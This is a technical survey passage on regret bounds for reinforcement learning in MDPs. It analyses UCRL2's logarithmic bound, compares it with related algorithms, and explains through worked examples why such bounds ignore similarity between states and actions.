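- **Visits.** The errors in the model shrink with the number of earlier visits to a pair, including visits in good episodes. The good episodes in between can therefore only reduce the errors in the bad ones. If a pair has n visits in bad episodes, its total is still at most (√2 + 1)·√n, as if those visits had come first and without interruption.
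- **Chance.** The number L is itself random. Jaksch and colleagues replace the Azuma–Hoeffding inequality by one of Freedman's, which takes account of the actual size of the fluctuations, and then allow for every possible value of L.
- **Wrong confidence sets.** They no longer set aside an allowance of √T for early mistakes. Instead they add up the failure probabilities of all steps, which come to less than δ.

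The printed proof's treatment of random fluctuations is incomplete. Whether an episode is ε-bad depends on the rewards during the episode, so it isn't known until the episode ends. Freedman's inequality requires that the decision to count a step depend only on what happened before that step. By selecting the episodes that went badly, the proof also selects unlucky transitions, whose fluctuations no longer average to zero. The same problem affects the random rewards.

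A simple repair is to bound the loss from bad luck in each episode separately and add up the bounds. There are at most SA·log₂(8T/(SA)) episodes, so this adds a term of order D²SA·log(T)²/ε to the loss. The ε-bound doesn't need the repair, because it follows from the square-root bound. Boone and Maillard list UCRL2 among the algorithms with logarithmic guarantees but don't mention the problem.

### From bad episodes to the gap bound

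To derive the gap bound, Jaksch and colleagues set ε = g/2 and add up three contributions to the regret.

The first part of the regret comes from episodes that lose more than g/2 per step. By the argument above, it is at most 2·34²·D²S²A·log(T/δ)/g. The argument fails with probability at most 3δ = 1/T, and the regret is then at most T, so this case adds at most 1 to the expected regret, which accounts for the 1 in the theorem.

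Episodes with an optimal policy also add to the regret, because they may start in a bad state. As in the square-root proof, Jaksch and colleagues allow a loss of D for each such episode. In the example, these losses add up to at most about 1,240 after a billion steps. The published formula leaves out this term, which grows with log(T) but is usually tiny compared with the main term.

That leaves episodes in which a non-optimal policy loses at most g/2 per step. Any non-optimal policy loses at least g per step in the long run, so after its settling time its expected loss is at least g/2 per step. An episode that loses less must therefore be shorter than the settling time. For example, the learner may have started in y, collected rewards for a while, and changed its policy before the wrong action in x had much effect.

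The doubling rule limits the number of these short episodes. An episode that ends because the count of a particular pair (s,a) has doubled contains at least twice as many visits to that pair as the previous such episode. After at most ⌈1 + log₂ τ(s,a)⌉ of these episodes, an episode contains at least τ(s,a) visits to the pair and is too long to count as short. Each earlier one adds at most τ(s,a) to the regret, and summing over all pairs gives the additive term.

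In the two-state example, a learner that starts in x and always plays the wrong action collects about 2.5 less than 0.5T over T steps, so its average reward is within g/2 = 0.05 of 0.5 after 2.5/0.05 = 50 steps. The optimal policy's average reward comes within g/2 of its long-run value after 48 steps. With seven episodes for each of the four state-action pairs, the additive term is 1,387, which is negligible next to the main term.

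The additive term can be much larger in MDPs that look almost the same. Suppose the process moves to a third state z, which gives no reward, with probability one in a million at each step. One action in z leads back to x and another stays in z. An extra action in x leads straight to z, which keeps the diameter at about 11. A policy that plays well in x but stays in z has a long-run average reward of 0, yet it earns about 0.6 per step until it first reaches z. Its settling time is about 12 million steps, and the additive term is about 300 million for most state-action pairs. Most of this is an artefact of the proof, since the policy loses almost nothing before it reaches z.

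The proof also gives a larger constant than the published formula, about 4·34² instead of 34². Setting ε = g/2 doubles the main term, and setting δ = 1/(3T) nearly doubles it again, because log(T/δ) becomes log(3T²), or about 2·log(T). In the two-state example, this raises the main term from 9.2 million to 37 million times log(T).

The published constant may still be correct, because 34 is larger than necessary. Keeping the proof's separate terms instead of rounding them up to 34 gives a main term in the example of only about 3.5 million times log(T) for large T. This calculation assumes that the published proof handles chance correctly.

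### What the reward gap measures

UCRL2 does not use the reward gap g, which appears only in its analysis. Since g compares whole policies, it weights each Bellman gap by the share of time a policy spends in that state. *When do discounted-optimal policies also optimize the gain?* (2023) uses this relation to show that in ergodic MDPs, where every policy keeps returning to every state, a policy is suboptimal if and only if it plays an action with a positive Bellman gap in some state.

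This also gives a way to compute g in an ergodic MDP. For each action with a positive Bellman gap, one removes the other actions in its state and solves the remaining MDP. The highest average reward among these solutions is that of the second-best policy. This requires solving at most SA MDPs, instead of evaluating all A^S policies.

Because of this weighting, a possible mistake in a rarely visited state can make the bound much larger. If the Bellman gap of 0.2 occurs in a state that every policy visits once in a thousand steps, g falls from 0.1 to at most 0.0002, and the main term of UCRL2's bound becomes at least 500 times larger.

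The learning problem has hardly become more difficult. In a bandit with the same gap, the wrong action would add regret of order log(T)/0.2, or 5·log(T). Because the state is rare, the necessary tries take longer to collect, but the learner doesn't need more of them, and each one doesn't add more regret.

The opposite problem arises with mistakes in a state that a policy leaves for good. These don't affect its average reward, so a policy with no other mistakes counts as optimal and g does not include them. The learner still loses reward whenever it passes through that state. The proof's allowance of D for each episode with an optimal policy can also be too small here, because a policy may achieve ρ* in the long run and still take a million steps to leave a state that another action leaves at once.

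Boone (2025), in *Asymptotically optimal regret in communicating Markov decision processes*, considers MDPs that a learner could confuse with the true one. They agree with it on all pairs that optimal policies keep visiting, but none of the true optimal policies is optimal in them. Boone proves that the rewards or transition probabilities of any such MDP differ from the true ones by at least g/(4D). Detecting a difference of size x takes on the order of 1/x² observations. For a difference of g/(4D), this is on the order of D²/g², the same ratio as in the limit on L.

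This worst case can be far from the actual MDP. In the two-state example, g/(4D) is 0.0025. For the wrong action to match the good one, its chance of reaching y must rise from 0.1 to 0.15, a change of 0.1 in the 1-norm. The true difference is 40 times the guaranteed one, so detecting it takes about 1/1,600 as many observations.

### When the logarithmic bound becomes the smaller one

A logarithm eventually falls below any multiple of √T, but the constants determine when. For a fair comparison, both bounds should concern expected regret. The conversion by Shihab and colleagues turns the square-root bound into 34·D·S·√(2AT·log(T)) + 1. Setting this equal to the main term of the gap bound gives

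T = 34²·D²S²A·log(T)/(2g²).

In the two-state example, the logarithmic bound is 46 million times log(T), and the two bounds cross after about 960 million steps. Both then equal about 190 million. Neither is informative at that point, because a learner that always plays the wrong action has lost only 96 million.

The crossing point depends on which versions of the bounds are compared. Against the high-probability bound with δ = 0.05, it is about 1.7 billion steps. With the larger constant from the proof, which makes the logarithmic bound 37 million times log(T), it is about 17 billion steps.

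The crossing time grows with 1/g². In the example with the rarely visited state, g fell by a factor of 500, so the bounds cross at least 250,000 times later. When the gap is small, the square-root bound is therefore the relevant one for any realistic run. The gap bound mainly shows that UCRL2's regret on a fixed MDP does not keep growing like √T.

### Earlier logarithmic bounds

Boone and Maillard trace logarithmic bounds for MDPs back to Agrawal and coauthors, who in 1988 treated every policy as an arm of a bandit. Their learner begins by running each policy in turn until the process returns to its starting state. With 10 states and 5 actions per state there are about 9.8 million policies, so this initial phase is extremely long.

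Burnetas and Katehakis avoided this in *Optimal Adaptive Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (1997) by giving an index to each action instead of each policy. The learner estimates the average reward and the bias from its data. For each action in its current state, it then computes the right-hand side of the Bellman equation under the most favourable plausible transition probabilities, and it plays the action with the highest value. The method's regret has the smallest possible constant in front of log(T), but the proof requires an irreducible MDP, in which every policy can get from any state to any other. The learner must also know in advance which transitions are possible.

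In 2008, Tewari and Bartlett, in *Optimistic Linear Programming gives Logarithmic Regret for Irreducible MDPs*, simplified the method and removed the need to know the possible transitions. Their algorithm, OLP, measures the distance between distributions by the 1-norm instead of the KL divergence, so the index of an action requires only a linear program. At each step, OLP works as follows:

1. It sets aside actions with too few tries, namely fewer than log²(n) in a state with n visits.
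2. It solves the estimated MDP with the remaining actions, which gives an estimate of the bias.
3. It computes an optimistic index for every action in the current state, including the ones it set aside.
4. It plays the action with the highest index, unless all actions that look optimal are about to have too few tries. In that case it plays one of those.

The constant in Tewari and Bartlett's bound is a sum over the suboptimal actions that some change in the transition probabilities could make optimal:

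Σ 2·Δ*(s,a)/K(s,a).

K(s,a) is the square of the smallest such change in the 1-norm. For the wrong action in the two-state example, Δ* is 0.2 and K is 0.1² = 0.01, so the constant is 40. They also give a simpler upper limit on the constant, 2SA·H²/Φ, where H is the longest expected trip between two states under an optimal policy and Φ is the smallest Bellman gap in the sum. In the example, this limit is 4,000.

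The constant is 40 in Tewari and Bartlett's bound and 9.2 million in UCRL2's, but UCRL2's bound holds for every T. Tewari and Bartlett's theorem describes the limit as T grows and doesn't give a number of steps after which it applies. Jaksch and colleagues point out that this bound and that of Burnetas and Katehakis both hide an additive term that is exponential in the number of states.

These algorithms also need irreducibility in order to explore. They are optimistic only about the current state and rely on the process to bring them back to every state often enough. In an MDP that is only communicating, the learner may have to deliberately travel to a state to learn about it. UCRL2 can plan such trips because it is optimistic about the whole MDP.

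UCRL, the 2006 predecessor of UCRL2, already had a logarithmic bound for every T, but with 1/g² in place of 1/g. Auer and Ortner bound the number of steps with a suboptimal policy by a term of order log(T)/g², then count up to one unit of regret for each step. The proof for UCRL2 bounds the number of such steps similarly, but uses the square-root argument to bound their total regret, which saves a factor of 1/g.

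The factor S⁵ in UCRL's bound arises because Auer and Ortner require the estimate of each transition probability to be accurate to within g/(2κS²), where κ measures how strongly errors in the transitions affect the long-run share of time spent in each state. The number of visits needed grows with the inverse square of this allowed error, which gives S⁴, and summing over state-action pairs gives another S. In the example, κ is 2.5, so each estimate must be accurate to within 0.005. With the constants from the proof, the bound is about 70 million times log(T).

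| Algorithm | Requirements | Gap in the bound | Valid for | Factor of log(T) in the example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Index policies (1997) | Irreducible MDP, known possible transitions | Bellman gaps | T → ∞ | The smallest possible |
| UCRL (2006) | Irreducible MDP | 1/g² | Every T | 70 million |
| OLP (2008) | Irreducible MDP, known rewards | Bellman gaps | T → ∞ | 40 |
| UCRL2 (2010) | Finite diameter | 1/g | Every T | 9.2 million |

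For MDPs with deterministic transitions, *Online Regret Bounds for Markov Decision Processes with Deterministic Transitions* proves a simpler logarithmic bound that corresponds to the one for bandits, with state-action pairs as the arms.

### Individual gaps in fixed-length episodes

For a related problem, researchers have proved regret bounds that hold for every run length and depend on the gaps of individual actions. In this problem, the learner plays K trials of H steps each, and the environment resets after each trial. These trials are also called episodes, but unlike UCRL2's episodes, they have a fixed length. A mistake can affect at most the H steps of its own trial, so H plays the role of the diameter.

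In this setting the gap Δₕ(s,a) is the expected loss, over the rest of the trial, from playing a in s at step h and optimally afterwards. It is the counterpart of the Bellman gap. Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Sharp Gap-Dependent Variance-Aware Regret Bounds for Tabular MDPs*, analyse an optimistic algorithm called MVP, which adds a bonus for uncertainty to the value of each action. With high probability, its regret is at most of order

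( Σ min{H²·log(K), V}/Δₕ(s,a) + N·min{H², V}/Δ_min + SAH⁴·max{S, H} ) · log(K),

up to logarithms of the other quantities. The sum runs over all suboptimal actions at all steps, N is the number of optimal ones, and Δ_min is the smallest positive gap. V measures how random the trials are. It is the largest expected total variance of a trial, given that the trial passes through some particular state at some particular step.

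Each suboptimal action thus contributes according to its own gap, and rarely visited states do not inflate the bound as they do when it depends on g. Earlier bounds of this type had H³, H⁵ or H⁶ where this one has at most H². MVP also has the best possible worst-case rate, √(H³SAK), up to logarithmic factors.

Chen and colleagues also prove that the first term is necessary, up to logarithmic factors. Their hard MDP shows why V must be conditional on reaching a state. In a simplified version with H = 10, the learner reaches a decision state in only about one trial in a hundred. There it chooses among actions that give a reward of 10 with probability close to one half and 0 otherwise. The variance over all trials is small because most trials never reach the decision state. But the reward in that state is very noisy, so ruling out an action with gap Δ takes on the order of 100·log(K)/Δ² tries,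 and the loss is of order 100·log(K)/Δ.

The term with Δ_min remains unsettled. Simchowitz and Jamieson showed in 2019 that optimistic algorithms of this type cannot avoid some dependence on Δ_min, and proved a lower bound of order S/Δ_min. The upper bound by Chen and colleagues is larger. They suggest that optimism itself causes the difficulty, since optimistic algorithms typically explore all actions that could still be optimal.

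The last term can dominate in small problems. In the two-state example with trials of 100 steps, ignoring constants and the common factor log(K), the sum over suboptimal actions is about 100,000, the term with Δ_min is about 1.2 million, and the last term is 4 × 10¹⁰. The bound depends more sharply on the gaps than UCRL2's does, but it is no better at predicting the regret of a short run.

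## Why the bounds take no account of similar states and actions

Every bound so far grows with the number of state-action pairs, even if many pairs are copies of each other. Suppose a building has 100 rooms, and each room has the same 10 levers. One lever pays 1 with probability 0.6, and the other nine pay 1 with probability 0.5. After each pull, the learner moves to a random room, possibly the same one, whichever lever it pulled. There are only ten unknown payout probabilities, but UCRL2 treats the building as an MDP with 1,000 unrelated pairs.

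The diameter of this MDP is 100, because a random move hits a particular room once in 100 steps on average. The best policy that is not optimal pulls a wrong lever in a single room. It visits that room in one step out of 100 and loses 0.1 there, so g is 0.001. The main term of UCRL2's logarithmic bound is therefore

34² × 100² × 100² × 10 × log(T)/0.001 ≈ 1.2 × 10¹⁵ × log(T).

No learner has to lose this much. In the long run, the best learner that has to work in every MDP of this size loses about 4,410·log(T), and a learner that knows the rooms are identical loses about 44·log(T). The factor of 100 comes from not generalising, that is, from not using data from one state-action pair to learn about another. The much larger ratio between 10¹⁵ and 4,410 has other causes.

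### Separate confidence sets

UCRL2 computes its estimates and confidence radii for each state-action pair using data only from visits to that pair. Any plausible values for one pair can therefore be combined with any plausible values for another.

Suppose the learner has pulled lever 7 99,000 times across the first 99 rooms and won half the time, but has never pulled it in room 100. The confidence set still contains MDPs in which lever 7 always pays in room 100 and pays half the time everywhere else. UCRL2 therefore values lever 7 in room 100 as if it always paid there.

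To rule out that a wrong lever gives as much reward as the best one, the learner needs a reward radius below 0.1. At step 10 million, with δ = 0.05, this takes about 9,350 pulls of the lever in the same room, or 8.4 million pulls for all 900 wrong room-lever pairs. If UCRL2 pooled each lever's pulls across rooms, 9,350 pulls of each of the nine wrong levers would be enough, or about 84,000 in total.

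The separate sets also simplify planning. Jaksch and colleagues can merge all plausible MDPs into one because every combination of plausible values for the state-action pairs is itself a plausible MDP. If the set contained only MDPs with identical rooms, some combinations would fall outside it, and the planner could no longer choose the values for one room independently of the others.

UCRL2B, the version by Fruit and colleagues, lowers the square-root bound for the building from about 31,600·√T to 3,160·√T, ignoring constants and logarithms. It still counts visits to each state-action pair separately, so the whole improvement comes from better use of each pair's own data. UCCRL, the algorithm in *Online Regret Bounds for Undiscounted Continuous Reinforcement Learning* (2013), instead divides a continuous state space into intervals and pools samples from all states in the same interval.

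### How the proof counts copies

The proof of the square-root bound counts visits to each state-action pair separately, which leads to the sum of √N(s,a) over all pairs. This sum is at most √(SAT). With a single room, this limit would be √(10T), or about 3,200 after a million steps. With 100 identical rooms, it is √(1,000T), or about 31,600. The limit is ten times higher because the error for a pair shrinks like 1/√n after n visits, so the early visits have the largest errors, and the learner has to repeat them in every room.

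A learner that has found the best lever stays below this limit, but it still visits all rooms in the building equally often because it has no control over where it goes next. If it always pulls the best lever, 100 pairs get T/100 visits each, and the sum is 100 × √(T/100) = 10·√T, compared with √T for one room. The copied rooms therefore still add a factor of 10 even after the learner has stopped making mistakes.

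Duplicate actions also increase the square-root bound. If every room had two copies of each lever, A would double and the bound would grow by a factor of √2, although the learner would have nothing new to learn. This matters in practice when actions are settings on a scale, such as motor speeds, because neighbouring settings usually have similar effects.

### What a guarantee for all MDPs requires

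No algorithm with the same guarantee could avoid this regret in the long run. Boone and Maillard represent a learner's assumptions about the environment by the class of MDPs it is tuned to. UCRL2's class contains all communicating MDPs with S states and A actions. A learner is consistent on a class if its expected regret grows more slowly than every positive power of T on each MDP in the class.

The unstructured class contains both the building with identical rooms and a building that differs only in room 100, where lever 7 pays with probability 0.61. A learner that plays well in the second building has to discover this lever, and pulls in the other 99 rooms don't help because both buildings have the same payoff probabilities there. The learner must therefore test lever 7 in room 100 even if it is in the first building. The same argument applies to each of the 900 wrong pairs of room and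 lever.

A general lower bound by Boone and Maillard gives the amount of testing. For each such alternative, the learner must collect evidence of about log(T), measured in KL divergence. A pull of a lever that pays with probability 0.5 supplies 0.0204 on average against the hypothesis that it pays with probability 0.6, so each wrong pair needs about 49·log(T) pulls. Each pull loses 0.1, and over 900 pairs the regret comes to

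900 × 0.1 × log(T)/0.0204 ≈ 4,410·log(T).

The alternatives can also change which room a lever leads to, but this makes no difference here because all rooms are equally valuable as long as the best lever gives the same reward in each.

If the learner knows that the rooms are identical, it only has to consider buildings where each lever has the same payout in every room. An alternative in which lever 7 is the best must raise its payout in all 100 rooms, so every pull of lever 7, in any room, is evidence against that alternative. The learner needs 49·log(T) pulls of each wrong lever across all rooms, and its regret is 9 × 0.1 × 49·log(T) ≈ 44·log(T). Over a million steps, this is about 680 pulls of each wrong lever in the whole building, whereas a learner that doesn't know the rooms are identical needs about 680 in each room.

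Both figures describe the limit as T grows. Over a limited time, a learner without this knowledge can still guess that the rooms are similar. After finding that lever 3 is the best in the first 20 rooms, it can try lever 3 first in the others, which reduces early regret if the rooms are identical. To remain consistent, however, it must eventually test the other levers in every room, so its regret still reaches 4,410·log(T) in the long run.

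The worst-case lower bound of order √(DSAT) also relies on state-action pairs being unrelated, because testing one candidate action in its hard MDP gives no information about the others.

### Missing generalisation and slack

UCRL2's logarithmic bound is about 2.6 × 10¹³ times the informed learner's 44·log(T), and the table breaks this ratio into its factors.

| Source | Factor |
|---|---|
| No generalisation between rooms | 100 |
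| The constant 34² | 1,156 |
| The square of the diameter | 10,000 |
| The second factor of S | 100 |
| The reward gap of 0.001 instead of the Bellman gap of 0.1 | 100 |
| Remaining difference | 2.3 |

Only the first row, the factor of 100, comes from the similarity between rooms. The other rows are slack and would be just as large in a building where every room had a different best lever. The UCRL2 bound and the 4,410·log(T) would be the same in that building, but the factor of 100 would disappear because knowledge of one room would be useless in the next.

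The bound is very loose mainly because it allows for differences between rooms that don't exist. Its D² factor covers the case where the learner ends up in a bad room and needs up to 100 steps to get out, but in this building no room is worse than any other.

Not generalising across states increases the square-root bound by a smaller factor. The worst-case rate is √(AT) for a bandit with 10 arms and √(SAT) for 100 unrelated rooms, a ratio of √100 = 10. UCRL2's bound is larger than √(SAT) by another factor of D√S = 1,000, ignoring constants and logarithms.

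### Adaptation without generalisation

The 10¹⁵ is an upper bound for the worst MDP in a class, so it does not predict UCRL2's regret in an easy one. The 4,410·log(T) is a lower bound, and it applies to UCRL2 because the algorithm's regret grows more slowly than every positive power of T on each communicating MDP. In the building with identical rooms, UCRL2's long-run regret must therefore be at least this large, and a better analysis could not show otherwise.

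UCRL2 can nevertheless adapt to MDPs that are easy for other reasons, with regret much lower than its bound, without knowing in advance that they are easy. This adaptation does not remove the factor that comes from learning each state-action pair separately.

### When actions do not affect the next state

Zanette and Brunskill (2018), in *Problem Dependent Reinforcement Learning Bounds Which Can Identify Bandit Structure in MDPs*, asked whether an algorithm for MDPs does as well as a specialised one when the next state has the same distribution whatever the learner does. Such problems are called contextual bandits. The building is one example, and a shop that recommends products to visitors who arrive in random order is another. The shop's software designer may not know whether recommendations change what visitors want later, and would like a general algorithm that does as well as a specialised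 one if they don't.

Their main theorem concerns UBEV-S, an optimistic algorithm for trials of fixed length H. On a contextual bandit, the leading term of its regret bound falls from H√(SAT) to √(SAT), the best possible rate for such problems. An appendix analyses the original UCRL2 in a similar way.

UCRL2's proof allows for a difference of D between the values of two states. In a contextual bandit, a good starting state is worth at most one unit of reward more than a bad one, since everything after the first step has the same distribution. UCRL2 doesn't know this, and its optimistic model may contain larger differences at first. But Zanette and Brunskill show that these differences are at most of order

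1 + D × (transition radius of a pair that the current policy uses).

The radius shrinks as the learner gathers data, provided that it keeps returning to every state. The proof ensures this by assuming a finite T_hit, the longest expected time between two states under any policy. The resulting regret is of order

S√(AT) + DS³A²√T_hit,

up to logarithms. The diameter now appears only in a term that doesn't grow with T, apart from logarithms. In the building, where T_hit is 100, the bound is 316·√T + 10¹¹, against 31,600·√T for the general bound. It becomes the smaller of the two after about 10 trillion steps.

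A second result applies if every state has an action that gives the highest reward available anywhere in the MDP. The building meets this condition because the best lever pays 0.6 in each room. All states are then equally valuable, so errors in the transition probabilities eventually stop mattering, and the regret is of order

√(SAT) + √(S·T_hit)·(SA)²·T* + DSA,

where T* is the longest expected time between two states under the optimal policy. For the building this is 31.6·√T plus about 10¹⁰, and it improves on the general bound after about 100 billion steps. If UCRL2 also knew the mean rewards, its regret would be exactly zero. Extended value iteration would give every room the same value from the start and choose the best lever everywhere, whatever the transition estimates were.

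UCRL2 therefore adapts to the absence of long-term consequences, and the leading term of its bound comes only from learning the rewards, which it does separately in each room. A bandit algorithm that treated the identical rooms as one would have a bound of order √(AT), or 3.16·√T. Zanette and Brunskill note that UCRL2 has an extra factor of √S and ask whether algorithms that group states together could remove it.

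### A queue with rarely visited states

The diameter can also overstate the difficulty of an MDP in which the learner rarely visits most states. *Reinforcement Learning in a Birth and Death Process*, by Anselmi, Gaujal and Rebuffi, studies a processor with a queue of up to S − 1 jobs. Jobs arrive at random with random sizes and deadlines, and leave when they finish or their deadlines pass. The learner chooses the processor's speed. A higher speed uses more energy, and each missed deadline carries a fixed penalty. The state is the number of jobs in the queue, so it changes by at most one per step.

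The diameter of this MDP is at least of order S^(S−2), which is 10⁸ for ten states, because filling the queue takes a long run of arrivals. A bound based on the bias span would be much tighter, but the span still grows in proportion to S.

Anselmi and colleagues change UCRL2 in two ways. The learner knows which transitions are possible, and its transition radius has no factor of √S. In the usual analysis this would improve the bound only by √S. The new analysis has a leading term of

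19·√(E₂·A·T·log(2AT)),

where E₂ has an upper limit that doesn't depend on S:

E₂ ≤ 60·e^(2λ/μ)·r_max²·(1 + λ²/μ²).

Here λ is the rate at which jobs arrive, μ the rate at which deadlines pass, and r_max the largest reward. If λ equals μ, the leading term is at most about 570·r_max·√(AT·log(2AT)) for any queue length. But this limit rises quickly with the load, and when λ is five times μ, the factor of 570 becomes about 110,000.

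Anselmi and colleagues' proof replaces two of the steps that make the general bound large. UCRL2's original proof multiplies each transition error by the diameter D. A step in the queue leads only to a neighbouring state, so D can be replaced by the difference in bias between neighbours, which they prove is at most 2·r_max·e^(λ/μ)·(1 + log(s)) in state s.

The other change concerns the sum over visits. Long queues are uncommon whatever the learner does, because deadlines remove jobs even when the processor is idle, and work can only shorten the queue. If the learner spends half its time in the first state, a quarter in the second, an eighth in the third and so on, the sum of √N(s) over the states is at most about 2.41·√T, however many states there are. If visits were spread evenly over 100 states, the sum would be 10·√T.

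Rare states add little to the regret because the learner seldom visits them. This benefit depends on uneven visits, so it would not help in the building, where the learner visits all rooms equally often. Anselmi and colleagues also point out that UCRL2 does not use the formula behind the queue, which essentially consists of λ, μ, the cost of a missed deadline and the energy cost of each speed. A learner that used it could estimate the arrival rate by combining observations from all states, whereas UCRL2 has to learn the effect of each speed separately in each state.

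The result shows how the regret eventually grows, but it guarantees nothing over a realistic run. The full bound has a second term of

97·r_max·D²·S·A·max{Q, T^(1/4)}·log²(2AT),

where Q is itself larger than 100·D². With ten states, two speeds and a diameter of 10⁸, this term is above 10³⁹, while the regret in T steps cannot exceed r_max·T. The number of states therefore drops out of the leading term but remains, in a very large expression, in the rest of the bound.

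### Grid worlds of increasing size

The two proofs describe MDPs in which UCRL2 does better than its general bound. *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Policy Advice* (Azar, Lazaric and Brunskill, 2013) reports an experiment in which UCRL2 performs poorly in MDPs with many similar states. The learner moves around a square grid with the actions up, down, left and right. In every cell, the same two actions are good and the other two are bad. A good action moves the learner in the intended direction with probability 0.85 and otherwise in one of the other three directions, unless there is a wall. A bad action leaves it in place with probability 0.85. The reward is −1 everywhere except in the four corners, where it is between 0.7 and 0.99.

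Azar and colleagues ran UCRL2 100 times on each of several grid sizes, for 100,000 steps per run. Its average loss per step rose significantly with the number of states, then levelled off because UCRL2 had effectively reached the largest regret possible in that many steps.

UCRL2's confidence radii explain the poor results. A grid with 64 states and four actions has 256 state-action pairs, so the average pair gets about 390 visits in 100,000 steps. With δ = 0.05, a pair needs about 3,700 visits before its transition radius drops below 2 and the data begin to rule out any next-state distributions. Fewer than 30 pairs can get that many visits, so for all the others, UCRL2's confidence set still includes every possible next-state distribution when the run ends. If the data were pooled over all cells, each action would have 25,000 tries on average.

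The experiment doesn't separate the effect of missing generalisation from that of slack. A larger grid has more state-action pairs to learn, a larger diameter and, through the factor of √S, wider confidence radii for each pair. UCRL2 would therefore do worse on larger grids even if the good actions varied from cell to cell.

Azar and colleagues compared UCRL2 with two learners that had much more information. Their own algorithm, RLPA, receives four policies, one of which is optimal, and treats them like the arms of a bandit. It estimates each policy's average reward from all the steps on which it followed that policy, so it doesn't need to estimate what happens in each cell. Its regret was essentially independent of the size of the grid. RLPA's guarantee doesn't depend on the number of states either, but it is no more informative here than UCRL2's. With four policies and δ = 0.05, it allows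 a regret of about 1.25 million in 100,000 steps, although with rewards between 0 and 1 the regret can't exceed 100,000.

The other learner, UCWM, receives four complete MDPs, one for each of four possible pairs of good actions, and has to find out which is the true one. It computes confidence intervals as UCRL2 does and plans only with the MDPs consistent with them. This is a form of generalisation, since data from one cell can rule out an MDP for the whole grid. UCWM had lower regret than RLPA on small grids but quickly lost this advantage as the grids grew.

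The likely reason is that UCWM still tests each state-action pair separately. In an interior cell, the transition distributions of a good and a bad action are 1.7 apart in the 1-norm. With UCRL2's radii and exact estimates, telling them apart takes about 5,100 visits to a single pair on a grid with 64 states, and this number grows in proportion to the number of states. Visits to the same action in other cells don't count towards it. Yet one failed move in an interior cell would identify a bad action, because a good action never leaves the learner where it is.

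## What it takes to use similarity between states

A learner can apply data from one state to another only if its user supplies a rule that connects the two states. A good rule removes MDPs from the confidence set without removing the true one. Researchers have proved regret bounds for several kinds of rule.

| Rule | What the learner must know | What replaces the visit count of a pair |
|---|---|---|
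| Equivalent pairs | Which pairs behave alike | Visits to all pairs of the same class |
| Smooth states | How quickly rewards and transitions change from state to state | Visits to all nearby states with the same action |
| Factored states | Which variables influence which | Visits with the same values of the relevant variables |
| Linear features | A short vector of numbers for each pair | The amount of data from pairs with similar vectors |

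### Equivalent pairs

Asadi, Talebi and colleagues (2019), in *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Exploiting State-Action Equivalence*, call two state-action pairs equivalent if they have the same mean reward and the same transition probabilities after sorting from largest to smallest. In a grid world, moving up in one cell is equivalent to moving right in another if both moves succeed, fail or slip sideways with the same probabilities. Grid worlds with between 84 and about 10,000 pairs have only six or seven classes under this definition. Without the sorting, almost every cell would need its own class, because moves from different cells lead to different places.

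C-UCRL takes as input the classes and, for each state-action pair, the order of the next states from most to least likely. It pools outcomes that have the same rank in this order, so a class with n visits in total has a single estimate with a confidence radius based on all n visits. An episode ends when the number of visits to a class has doubled. The states themselves stay separate because the learner still has to navigate between them.

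C-UCRL gives all state-action pairs in a class the same estimate and radius, but lets the planner choose a plausible distribution for each pair separately so that extended value iteration remains usable.

In the regret proof, the sum of √N(s,a) over all pairs becomes a sum of √n over the C classes, which is at most √(CT). The transition error is then of order

D × √S × √(CT) = D√(SCT),

which is smaller than UCRL2's DS√(AT) by a factor of √(SA/C). In the building with identical rooms, C is 10 and SA is 1,000, so the bound shrinks by a factor of 10.

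The published theorem leaves D out of the leading term, although the last steps of the proof still contain it. The omission must be an error, because if every state-action pair forms its own class, the learner has no extra knowledge, and the lower bound of order √(DSAT) rules out a leading term without D. Correcting it does not change the factor √(SA/C) relative to UCRL2, whose bound also contains D.

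Asadi and colleagues tested C-UCRL on a version of RiverSwim in which every policy keeps returning to all states. It has two actions and six classes, regardless of the number of states. With 25 states, the formula predicts an improvement by a factor of √(50/6) ≈ 2.9 over a UCRL2 with tighter confidence sets, and the measured factor was about the same. With 50 states, the predicted factor is 4.1 and the measured factor was about 8, which they attribute to UCRL2's long initial phase.

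Much of the gain depends on knowing the order of the next states. If the learner knows the classes but has to estimate the order, C-UCRL's radius for a class is the average of its pairs' radii, weighted by their visits. When all pairs have been visited equally often, this average is about the same as the radius of a single pair, so pooling barely helps. It helps rare pairs more. For example, a pair with 10 visits that shares a class with a pair with 1,000 visits gets a radius about nine times smaller than it would have alone.

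If the learner doesn't know the classes either, C-UCRL estimates them from the data by repeatedly merging groups of pairs whose sorted estimates differ by no more than their radii allow. Asadi and colleagues prove that the final groups match the true classes with high probability if every pair has enough visits and different classes are clearly separated. With 25 states, two actions, δ = 0.05 and classes at least 0.5 apart in the 1-norm, this requires about 3,600 visits to every pair, including pairs that no good policy would use.

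This version has no regret bound. In the experiments, it had lower regret than UCRL2 on RiverSwim with constant returns, but slightly higher regret on ordinary RiverSwim and on a four-room grid.

Incorrect equivalence classes can cause permanent errors. Suppose the user in the two-state example declares the two actions in x equivalent. The learner then has a single estimate for both, between 0.1 and 0.15, and its confidence radius shrinks towards zero. The two actions always look equally good, so the learner may play the wrong one forever and lose 0.1 per step. More data cannot correct this, because the learner never compares the two actions.

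### Smooth states

If the state is a number between 0 and 1, such as a position or a temperature, exact equivalence is too much to ask for. UCCRL, which pools samples within intervals, needs only a limit on how quickly the MDP changes. For any two states s and s′ and every action a,

|r(s,a) − r(s′,a)| ≤ L·|s − s′|^α and ‖p(·|s,a) − p(·|s′,a)‖₁ ≤ L·|s − s′|^α.

The learner takes L, α and an upper bound H on the bias span as inputs. When α = 1, the condition is Lipschitz continuity, so the difference grows at most in proportion to the distance.

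With n equal intervals, UCCRL adds the largest possible difference within an interval, L/n^α, to both confidence radii, and this term does not shrink with more data. The statistical part of the transition radius is also twice as large as UCRL2's would be with n states, because the samples in one interval come from slightly different distributions and so the inequality that UCRL2 uses for transitions does not apply.

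The number of intervals then involves a trade-off. With n intervals in place of S states, the statistical part of the regret is of order nH√(AT). The grouping error costs up to about HL/n^α per step, so the bound in *Online Regret Bounds for Undiscounted Continuous Reinforcement Learning* is of order

nH√(AT) + HL·T/n^α,

up to logarithms. More intervals increase the first term and reduce the second. Ignoring H, L and A, the two are equal when n^(1+α) = √T, so n = T^(1/(2+2α)), and the regret is of order T^((2+α)/(2+2α)). For α = 1 this is T^(3/4). In a run of a million steps, the learner would use about 32 intervals.

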